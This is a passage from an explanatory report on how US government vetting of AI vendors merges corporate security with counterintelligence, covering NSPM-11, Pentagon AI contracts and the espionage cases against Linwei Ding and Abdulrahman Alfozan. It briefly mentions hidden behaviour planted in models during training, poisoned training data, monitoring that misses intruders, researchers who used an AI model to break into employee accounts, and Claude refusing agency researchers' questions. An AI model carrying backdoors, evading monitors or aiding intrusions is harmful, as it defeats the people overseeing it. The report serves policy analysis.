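# Government Vetting of AI Vendors as Corporate Security and State Counterintelligence Merge

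## How AI companies became part of national security

When a government vets AI vendors, it decides which companies' AI its armed forces, intelligence agencies and other offices may use, and on what conditions. These vendors sell AI models, or products that run on them, to the government or its contractors. The process resembles the older practice of vetting arms makers and telephone suppliers, but AI vendors are in an unusual position. They supply the military, and foreign spies want what they have. Because anyone with an account can try to misuse a model, vendors also keep records of attackers that security agencies would like to read. As a result, a company protecting its trade secrets and a state looking for foreign agents often examine the same evidence.

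### The AI supply chain, layer by layer

The AI supply chain consists of the many things an AI product depends on that its buyer never sees: chips, data centres, training data, software, staff, resellers, and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which make up the model itself). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on June 5, covers AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. It officially describes most of this supply chain as an "AI technology stack" with five layers: hardware and infrastructure, data pipelines and labelling, models, the security measures around models, and applications. The definition doesn't include people, though they work at every layer.

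The memorandum also defines AI security as protection of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. An attacker could compromise these by stealing a system, corrupting it or cutting off access to it.

| Layer | Steal | Corrupt | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networks | Chip designs; data passing through the cloud | Tampered parts; hijacked administrator controls | Chip embargo or blockade; attack on a data centre |
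| Data pipelines and labelling | Training sets, including military data | False or mislabelled examples | Loss of a data supplier |
| Models | Weights; training methods; abilities, copied through the model's answers | Hidden behaviour planted during training | Withdrawal or disabling of the model |
| Security measures | Knowledge of how filters and monitors work | Monitoring that misses the intruder | Defenders locked out of their own tools |
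| Applications | Users' questions, files and results | False summaries or recommendations | Outage of a tool that staff rely on |

Most of these are possibilities that follow from how the systems work, and the public evidence for them is uneven. The most recent case involves infrastructure. In November 2026 Reuters reported that hackers had entered Cloud One, an Air Force platform that holds applications for command and control, logistics and personnel data. According to DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026), the Air Force discovered the intruders during an upgrade, months into a breach that had reached the "control plane", from which administrators run the rest of the platform. It is still unclear who the hackers were. The Associated Press reported that they compromised no classified or mission-critical system, and two of the experts DefenseScoop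 interviewed thought they probably did not need AI.

The case is relevant to AI vendors because Cloud One runs on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, all of which have also agreed to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. DefenseScoop does not trace the breach to any of the four companies. But no test of an AI model would find a weakness in the cloud infrastructure it runs on.

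*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, a command platform that the military uses in many targeting operations, as a store of data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web. The system is exposed to data poisoning because foreign intelligence services can publish on the open web, although poisoning is hard to document.

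A thief can steal a model by breaking in and copying its weights, or by opening an account, asking the model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation in April 2026. The military can also lose access to a model. In the best-documented US case, the Pentagon itself expelled an American vendor after a dispute over terms, and no foreign state was involved. NSPM-11 reflects that experience. Its rule against outsiders disabling a military AI system covers suppliers as well as enemies, with the phrase "no commercial entity or adversary".

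AI applications can also reveal sensitive information that no single file contains. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a hypothetical from Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments, each properly protected. Someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the system produces an assessment of military weakness that nobody had written or classified. Lee sells security products, but his example requires no unusual technology. The Pentagon has also launched a pilot that uses AI to manage classification itself, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Anyone able to corrupt such a tool might influence what the department treats as secret.

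### From Project Maven to the classified networks

Private firms have supplied the US military since the country's founding, but the terms have changed. Toh and Mullins write that government planners set prices and allocated scarce materials during the Second World War. By the end of the 1970s, the government was handing more and more development to industry and had lost some of its own capacity to build and maintain technology. Toh and Mullins want much of that capacity restored, which gives them a reason to stress the loss, but the loss does explain why the Pentagon bought AI instead of building some itself.

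Accounts of AI companies' role in national security usually start with Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to identify objects in images with machine learning. Google, the main industrial partner, withdrew the next year after thousands of its employees protested. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) treats the episode as one example of the mixed results several administrations had in trying to coax Silicon Valley into defence contracts. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over Google's contract. It also owns the Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of the project, and licenses it to the military, although public money paid for its development.

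Large language models came in through Palantir too. Under a 2024 deal, Fortune (2026) reports, Palantir and Amazon Web Services supplied the secure software and cloud services that let Claude, the model made by Anthropic, run on classified networks. Anthropic dates its support for the military to June of that year. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, says that no frontier company had deployed on those networks before, and names intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among the uses. (A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. "Department of War" is the administration's name, since September 2025, for the Department of Defense.)

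On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced direct contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each is worth up to $200 million, so total spending could reach $800 million but might be far lower.

Seven months later, the Pentagon had four frontier companies under contract. But Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported on February 19 that Anthropic's Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, while OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok ran in unclassified ones. xAI agreed on February 23 to classified use of Grok, according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*. OpenAI's amended contract is dated February 27. Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and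 in early March the Pentagon formally excluded it as a supply chain risk. That decision was still in litigation on November 18, when the government opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic was not included. Some news reports count seven companies because the morning's release named seven and Oracle joined later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's grades for its secret and most sensitive networks.

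The eight companies do different things. According to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide the computing on which models run. NVIDIA contributes open models that the military can inspect and modify. Reflection, a startup backed by NVIDIA, had not yet released a model when the Pentagon agreed to bring its products onto secret networks. Newer entrants told Reuters, in a report The Indian Express published as *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, that getting onto secret and top-secret systems now took under three months, down from 18 or more. Those figures come from the vendors and don't show whether the department reduced waiting time or checking.

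GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, had more than 1.3 million users after five months, by the War Department's count. In late summer the department added ChatGPT and Grok to the platform, which had begun with Gemini, and opened them to 3 million military and civilian workers, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

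### What the dependence consists of

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that relying on one model would be a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier might fall behind. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael estimated on September 10 that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, with the rest due to move by the end of the month. In late October, Toh and Mullins still doubted that the military had found an adequate replacement. But much of the trouble they cite dates from March, so Michael's estimate is better evidence of the situation in the autumn, although he has a stake in the switch.

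Even by his account, the move took more than half a year. Military staff told Reuters they were reluctant to give up Claude. Breaking Defense reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, was using Anthropic's Mythos model in June, three months after the Pentagon excluded the company.

Having more vendors makes a single model easier to replace, but it does less to reduce dependence on the layer below, where the same four cloud companies recur. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the new policy by Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer. Nguyen starts from this dependence. He writes that the national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own, cannot replicate the technology,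 and cannot easily walk away from it. On that view, vetting is one of the few ways the government can set terms for companies it already needs, and has little to do with keeping bad suppliers out.

### NSPM-11 and the offer to industry

NSPM-11 is the administration's attempt to manage that need. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, NSM-25, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* blames for dangerous dependence on single vendors. That blame is a little convenient, since Claude was still alone on the classified networks in February 2026, more than a year into Trump's term.

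The policy has four pillars. *Adoption* means getting the most advanced models to national security staff without delay, through close partnerships with industry. *Adaptation* means fitting commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers to the mission, and building systems in-house where commercial products are inadequate. *Assurance* means ensuring that systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, which includes testing them and making sure no vendor can switch them off. *Accountability* means prohibiting censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and keeping commanders and agency heads responsible for how their people use AI. Agencies are to terminate contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with these pillars.

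Nguyen reads the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards. That reading is fair, but the memorandum does not settle which takes priority when a new model is ready and its tests are unfinished. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. He sees the weak point in enforcement, since this kind of accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum and Executive Order 14409 together as a turn away from a hands-off approach. The order, issued June 2, set up voluntary government review of powerful models before release.

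For the merging of corporate and state security, the passage to look at is section 4(c). It gave the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA Director 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect leading American AI, including from distillation. The partnerships may cover:

- sharing threat intelligence;
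- joint red-team exercises, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses;
- help with personnel vetting;
- security research that companies cannot do alone;
- the physical and cyber security of data centres;
- technical support like that which defence manufacturers receive.

Personnel vetting stands out because when a government helps a private company vet staff for work on a product the company owns and sells to the public, it is doing counterintelligence for that company. Section 4(c) uses the word "willing", so it does not require any company to accept the help or to tell the government anything in return.

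### Supplier, target and witness

Industrial intelligence is information a company gathers to protect its secrets and understand threats, including records of who attacks or misuses its systems. Counterintelligence is a state's work to detect and stop spying, sabotage and recruitment by foreign powers. Their aims differ, so a company that finds a thief generally wants him out quickly and without publicity, while a counterintelligence service may prefer to watch him for a while and learn whom he works for.

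The same records at an AI vendor can serve both corporate security and state counterintelligence. Suppose a company notices a few thousand accounts asking its model unusually systematic questions. Its lawyers would see a breach of the terms of service, and its engineers would see distillation, the use of a model's answers to train another model. If a foreign ministry is paying for the accounts, the log of payments, addresses and questions is also evidence of a state operation, and the company may be the only party that has it. If the same model runs on a military network, investigators can also use the log to infer some of what the adversary knows about the military's own tools.

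The 2025 contracts show how closely AI companies and the Pentagon were already working before NSPM-11. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Under all four agreements, the Pentagon may brief the companies on operational missions, threats and plans for AI. The companies brief the Pentagon on their models and on where the technology is heading, and take part in exercises to forecast risks. Google agreed to inform the Pentagon about the AI tactics of US adversaries, in classified and unclassified sessions. OpenAI's February 2026 amendment allows its engineers to work inside military commands. OpenAI has also hired Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, as a national security adviser, according to Mint's *Why Sam Altman Needs An Ex-US Army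 Secretary At OpenAI*.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest, and that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favoured risks that suit them. She was talking about the dangers of the models, but her complaint applies at least as well to security, because a vendor that reports a theft of its model weights gives its biggest customer a reason to doubt it. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to report such thefts within 72 hours. The bill's stated purpose is to protect the department from counterintelligence risks, and it would give the government a legal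 right to information from companies' internal security records.

### How this differs from the cleared defence contractor

The United States has long trusted private companies with secrets. A traditional cleared contractor, such as a maker of missile guidance systems, holds a facility clearance, puts its staff through government background checks, submits to inspection and must report suspicious contacts. The system has its failures, but its logic is simple because the secrets belong to the government, which decides what is classified, shares the information for a contract and can take it back.

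That logic fits AI vendors badly. Under US classification rules, information generally qualifies only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. A frontier AI company trains its model with private money, for the public market, before any agency signs a contract. The weights may be worth more to a foreign intelligence service than many classified documents, but they are still a trade secret. If the missile maker loses its drawings, the government has lost its own information and has an established procedure for dealing with the damage. An AI company owns its weights and would be the first to know if they were lost, and it can decide how much to disclose unless a law or contract provides otherwise.

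Classified deployments fall partly under something like the old clearance regime. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only service with cleared OpenAI staff in the loop. The clearance requirements cover those employees and the government's data, but not the training run that produced the model or the uncleared colleagues who worked on it. Section 4(c) offers AI companies the kind of technical support that defence manufacturers get, without the duties that come with a clearance.

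### Five things to vet

After the Cloud One breach, Taylar Rajic of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told DefenseScoop that it was unclear how the Defense Department vets its vendors. Part of the difficulty is that "the vendor" covers five separate things, and good evidence about one is little help in judging the rest.

An official vetting the *company* needs to know who owns it, who funds it, who could put pressure on it, and whether it can keep a secret. Vetting the *product* is a technical check of whether this version of the model does what the seller claims and whether it does anything else. Vetting the *contract* means establishing what each side may do with the system and who can change or stop it. Vetting the *people inside* means finding out who can reach the weights, the training process or the government's data, and whether a foreign state could recruit or coerce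 them. Vetting the *users* means finding out who is really behind an account and what they want from it.

The Anthropic case shows that the government can exclude a vendor for reasons unrelated to foreign ownership or disloyal staff. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence on which an appeals court upheld the exclusion in September. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. These were matters of product behavior and contract, so an official who had checked only Anthropic's owners and employees would not have foreseen them. A district court, ruling on a parallel law, had found no bad motive on the company's part.

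Users are the easiest of the five to overlook because they are the vendor's customers and have no dealings with the government. Yet a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers it gets from the vendor's. This requires no insider or break-in, only accounts that look like any other customer's, so it can happen even to a company with clean ownership, a well-tested model, a tight contract and loyal staff.

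## Assessing the threat of espionage against AI companies

Distillation is one way to steal from an AI company, but an engineer can also copy files, and a hacker can break into the staff chat. Before officials decide how much protection to demand from a vendor, they need some idea of how often these thefts happen and who is behind them. Public evidence is limited and varies widely in quality. A single news story may cite a jury's verdict, an FBI director's press statement, and a warning from someone who sells security software.

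The evidence can be sorted into five grades by how rigorously each claim has been tested, so a low-grade claim can still be true. A *conviction* means prosecutors proved the acts in the charge, and only those acts, beyond reasonable doubt. A *charge* means a judge or grand jury found enough evidence to start a case, before the accused has had a proper chance to answer it. An *official assessment* may rest on secret intelligence that outsiders cannot check. A *company statement* comes from the party that knows most and may also have most to lose. Everything else is *opinion*, including expert opinion that may well be right.

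### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-tested case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom Google hired in 2019 to work on its supercomputing data centres. On January 29, 2026, after an 11-day trial in San Francisco, a federal jury convicted him of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Yet in October, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint still said that Ding had given the material to China, which no court ever found.

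The former Google engineer took designs for the hardware and software that train and run large models. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists details of Google's custom AI chips, its graphics-processor systems, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The list does not include any model weights.

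Without hacking, Ding copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, the government counted 1,255 documents totaling roughly 14,000 pages. It said 105 of the documents were trade secrets. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer.

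Google took about a year and a half to act after Ding's first upload. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup, founded another, and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. While he was in China, he had a former intern swipe his badge at Google's offices. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), the scheme ended when Google learned that he had given a public presentation to investors in China and locked him out of its network. His lawyers argued that the documents were hardly secret, since more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. The jury rejected that as a defence to theft, but an official vetting a vendor should still want to know how many people can open its sensitive documents.

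The espionage counts failed over Ding's intent at the time of the thefts. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. It does not require that the government sponsored or coordinated the theft, as Judge Chhabria had ruled in 2025, according to Courthouse News. Prosecutors still had to show Ding's intent when he stole, and their evidence of his interest in Chinese state bodies came mostly from the autumn of 2023, months after the last upload. It included his application to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. Ding made the December download after that application, but Chhabria said prosecutors had not argued at trial that the download was itself a theft. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*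 (2026) reproduces a passage in which Chhabria wrote that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* sums up the result by saying that the government "proved a theft and did not prove a state". The espionage acquittal turned partly on how prosecutors had framed the charges, so it leaves open whether Chinese agencies would eventually have got Google's designs. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, and nearly $190,000 in restitution.

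### The recorder behind the television

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI says it used its own models to trace the device to an employee, then called the FBI. On October 9, agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that he had previously worked at Meta.

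The following allegations come from the complaint, as summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The recorder was installed around September 28. The room had no camera then, but cameras elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near it about half a dozen times that month, although he was not authorised to use the room. OpenAI added a camera, which filmed him entering and checking behind the television on October 5. The same day, security staff found a bag elsewhere in the building containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder.

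Investigators also allege that Alfozan used a workplace productivity tool to look up building addresses, meeting rooms, and the rooms' capacities and calendars, according to KSAT's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). RMF24's *Podsłuch w sercu OpenAI. Urządzenie ukryto za telewizorem*, a Polish radio report relaying the BBC's account, adds that he allegedly looked for ways to build, disguise and remotely operate recording equipment. According to The Indian Express, a later court filing says he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

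Prosecutors have charged him with one offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. He pleaded not guilty on November 6. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

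In the press release announcing the arrest, FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting such technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton used the occasion to praise President Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force". Prosecutors were more careful in court, saying in mid-November that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*.

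On November 23, prosecutors filed stronger evidence. They had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings from OpenAI made throughout September, many of which discussed "what may be trade secrets". He had sorted the files by date, renamed them by content and apparently uploaded some to Dropbox. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) adds that his phone held a photograph of what appeared to be a confidential term sheet for a partnership with another company. The next day Magistrate Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond anyway, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The investigation continues, and his trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027.

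The Saudi connection is the hardest part to assess. *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* (Metz and Mekelburg) reports prosecutors' claims that a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative, and that he was applying to a leadership programme in Riyadh. The Saudi consulate had offered to put up his whole bond. His lawyers say he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government. Such contacts are about as consistent with an engineer looking for his next job as with an agent, and Ding's case shows how hard it is to tell the two apart in front of a jury.

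### Guards, recruiters and former spies

AI companies were preparing for spies well before the recorder turned up. One scenario in OpenAI's training sessions, according to people who spoke to the Journal, involves a stranger who keeps coming to a playground with a child, asks an employee about work, and turns out to be a spy. The company also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given employees similar warnings.

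Companies are also hiring people who used to do this work for governments. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, on its board and its safety and security committee in June 2024. Anthropic added David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former NSA cybersecurity director, to the national security advisory council it launched in August 2025. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that openly advertised counterintelligence jobs are new at frontier AI companies and mostly pay $200,000 to $500,000 a year. OpenAI was advertising for a senior global security investigator with counterintelligence skills, and Anthropic was advertising for an engineer to track sophisticated attackers.

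ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, has done more than most companies to counter espionage. It set up an Intelligence Fusion Centre, hired a former deputy director of Dutch military intelligence in 2024, and has advertised for an intelligence officer in Taiwan, home of its biggest customer. The Taiwan job requires at least ten years in counterintelligence and covers sabotage and terrorism as well as spying.

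All this is decent evidence of what the companies fear, since they are paying for it, but weaker evidence of what has happened to them. The defences also may not match the attacks. Roman Rozhavsky, who runs the FBI's counterintelligence division, says online recruitment has largely replaced the methods seen in spy films. As Steptoe summarises his account, foreign officers pose as consulting firms, commission a harmless research paper, and then ask for something more sensitive. Some get hired for remote jobs under stolen identities. This is an official assessment reported second-hand, but if it is right, spies are now more likely to approach people online than at a playground. Neither scenario resembles the case of Ding, who took documents from his own desk.

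### The complaints from inside OpenAI

Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the recorder. In the Reuters report in The Indian Express, five people familiar with the company's practices said staff had been warning leaders and the board about security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

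Their main complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could read the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. Staff also kept much of the research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three people said that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the "sandboxes" in which researchers stress-test new models, even though employees often modified these tools.

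In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He showed it to some board members later that year, after a hacker had stolen details about GPT-4 from the company. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. Even that access could have exposed sensitive information if staff were discussing research on those channels.

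In reply, OpenAI says it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. It says much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. It also says it now reviews its internal tools regularly and has restricted access to sensitive research, which comes close to admitting that it used to do less. One source said that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

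One piece of outside evidence supports the former employees, most of whom are anonymous and may think badly of the companies they left. The cybersecurity firm Hacktron AI says that in July 2026 three of its researchers used one of Anthropic's models to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps against similar attacks. In late October, a startup called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Slack channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data accessed included business contacts and basic account records.

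### Feith's counterintelligence map

David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, has made the fullest case that the government should treat espionage against AI companies as its own problem. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his written testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, he says that during the Cold War, and even after 2001, much of the most sensitive American technology sat in government laboratories, military sites, classified programmes and a fairly small defence industry. Today private companies hold a great deal of it. He argues that Chinese intelligence will go where the technology is, so counterintelligence has to go there too.

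His map covers five areas: land around military bases, the power grid and data-centre hardware, frontier AI companies, advanced chips, and startups. He wants the government and industry to organise against hacking, compromised insiders and distillation at the AI companies. The government would supply classified threat intelligence and help with investigations and vetting, while the companies would meet serious standards for access, monitoring and incident response.

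The most original part of Feith's testimony concerns startups. A small company can become strategically important within months, when a prototype suddenly works, and Feith says the government has no systematic way to notice. He calls that moment the "counterintelligence threshold" and proposes that the government offer companies that cross it a named contact, threat briefings and voluntary security assessments. Heavier duties would follow only if a company took on classified information or sensitive contracts. He does not say how anyone would measure the threshold. If officials set it too low, they would have to brief too many companies, but if they set it too high, they might not reach a company until after its technology had been stolen.

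Other former officials gave the same committee similar testimony on July 21, 2026. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said a Chinese intelligence officer today would be looking at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, once Trump's national security adviser, said the long focus on terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place people in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, agreed that private companies were now among the targets. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) notes that the White House has told national security agencies to help protect American AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it like the one it set up for quantum technology.

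Under the five grades, nearly all of this is opinion from people who once had access to better evidence. The only court case Feith cites on insiders is Ding's, and he relies on an espionage verdict that the judge overturned in August. He mentions no instance of a foreign state stealing a frontier model's weights. These gaps don't defeat his argument, because it is mainly about motive. If a model is worth billions of dollars and might help win a war, a capable intelligence service would be negligent not to try to get it. That is a good reason to expect attempts, but an official can't infer from it how many there have been or how many succeeded.

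### Reasons to discount the alarm

Sceptics can point out that, after years of warnings, the public record contains only one conviction of an AI company's employee in which prosecutors alleged that a foreign government would benefit, and a judge threw out that part of the conviction. In February 2026 prosecutors charged three more engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* says confidential data went to unauthorised locations, including Iran. This is an allegation, and data reaching Iran would not show that the Iranian state had obtained it.

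American prosecutors have also suspected foreign government involvement that they could not prove. In an earlier case, a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a scientist they had accused of deceiving NASA over research grants, after finding no evidence that he intended to do so, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Justice Department gave up its case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, on terms that bar it from bringing the charges again. Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought Ding's case had it involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

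Much of the theft may be for ordinary commercial gain. The Journal describes litigation between Apple and OpenAI over claims that poached employees took confidential files, and a suit by xAI against an engineer who left for OpenAI. Some of the chip designs in Ding's case were valuable because they gave Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft. Even when commercial theft doesn't show espionage, it gives a government customer good evidence about a company's security, because an employee who can take files to a rival could also take them to a foreign intelligence service.

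Some of those warning about espionage benefit from concern about it. Randy Watt, who told the Journal that "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", runs a firm that sells threat assessments. The startup chief who questioned whether AI companies can manage insider risk sells software for managing it, and an investor in his company explained in the same article why AI companies are such attractive targets. Law firms and recruiters also benefit. Officials gain budgets and authority, and the difference between the press release about Alfozan and the judge's remark six weeks later shows how far their claims can exceed their evidence.

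The warnings may still be accurate, and AI companies also have reasons to understate the threat. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations that may exceed $1 trillion each, and a serious theft would be awkward to disclose. The former OpenAI employees who complained about the code repository were not selling a product. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. He had received hundreds of thousands of dollars for passing on private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom. AI companies also hold enormous quantities of user records.

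### Why the cases cannot give the true rate

A small number of cases could mean that spying is rare or that companies rarely catch it. The number of public cases is roughly the number of thefts multiplied by three probabilities: that the company notices, that it goes to the authorities instead of quietly firing someone, and that prosecutors bring a charge. If each probability is one half, one theft in eight becomes public, and two public cases would imply sixteen thefts. If each is one in ten, one theft in a thousand becomes public, and two cases would imply two thousand thefts. The cases above don't provide enough information to estimate any of the three probabilities.

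The cases that do surface are probably not typical either.

| Incident | Grade | What exposed it | Link to a foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google, 2022–23 | Conviction for theft | His public talk to investors in China | Judge found the evidence insufficient |
| Alfozan at OpenAI, 2026 | Charge of unlawful interception | Staff found a recorder behind a television | No charge alleges one |
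| Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI, July 2026 | Company statements | The researchers told OpenAI | None known; security researchers |
| Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic, reported October 2026 | Company statements | The startup said it had done it | None known; a security startup |

In every row, someone left an obvious trace or came forward. A competent foreign service tries to do neither, so the record is skewed towards amateurs and people with a reason to publicize what they did. Even the Alfozan case may include a long period of recording that nobody noticed. Prosecutors say he recorded meetings throughout September, but OpenAI found the recorder behind the television two days after it was allegedly installed. If they are right, that device cannot account for the recordings from most of the month.

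Court cases also take years. Ding's first upload was in May 2022, his indictment came in March 2024, and the espionage question was not settled until August 2026. A wave of spying that began last year, when the models became much more valuable, would barely show up in convictions yet. The count could also rise without any increase in spying, if companies monitored better or prosecutors became more willing to bring cases.

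A high estimate of the number of spies still needs evidence. Watt's rule of thumb implies that companies catch about one spy in seven, but he gives no basis for it. If every discovered spy is treated as proof of many more, and every year without a discovery as proof that the spies are skilled, no evidence could disprove the argument.

Officials can learn more by examining how well a vendor detects spying. They can ask how many people can open its most sensitive documents, and whether anyone would notice an employee uploading a thousand of them to a private account. They can also ask the vendor to hire testers to attempt such uploads, and count how many attempts its security staff catch. Catching two out of ten would be a poor result, but still a useful one. If a company has never run such a test, its assurance that it has found no spies is very weak evidence that it has none.

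## Sharing intelligence between AI companies and security agencies

An AI company can interview an employee it suspects, but it knows its customers mostly through their usage records. It can tell security agencies what suspicious accounts have done, and the agencies can tell it what to look for next. The most detailed public result so far is a September 8, 2026, advisory in which three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation.

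### How a usage record becomes state intelligence

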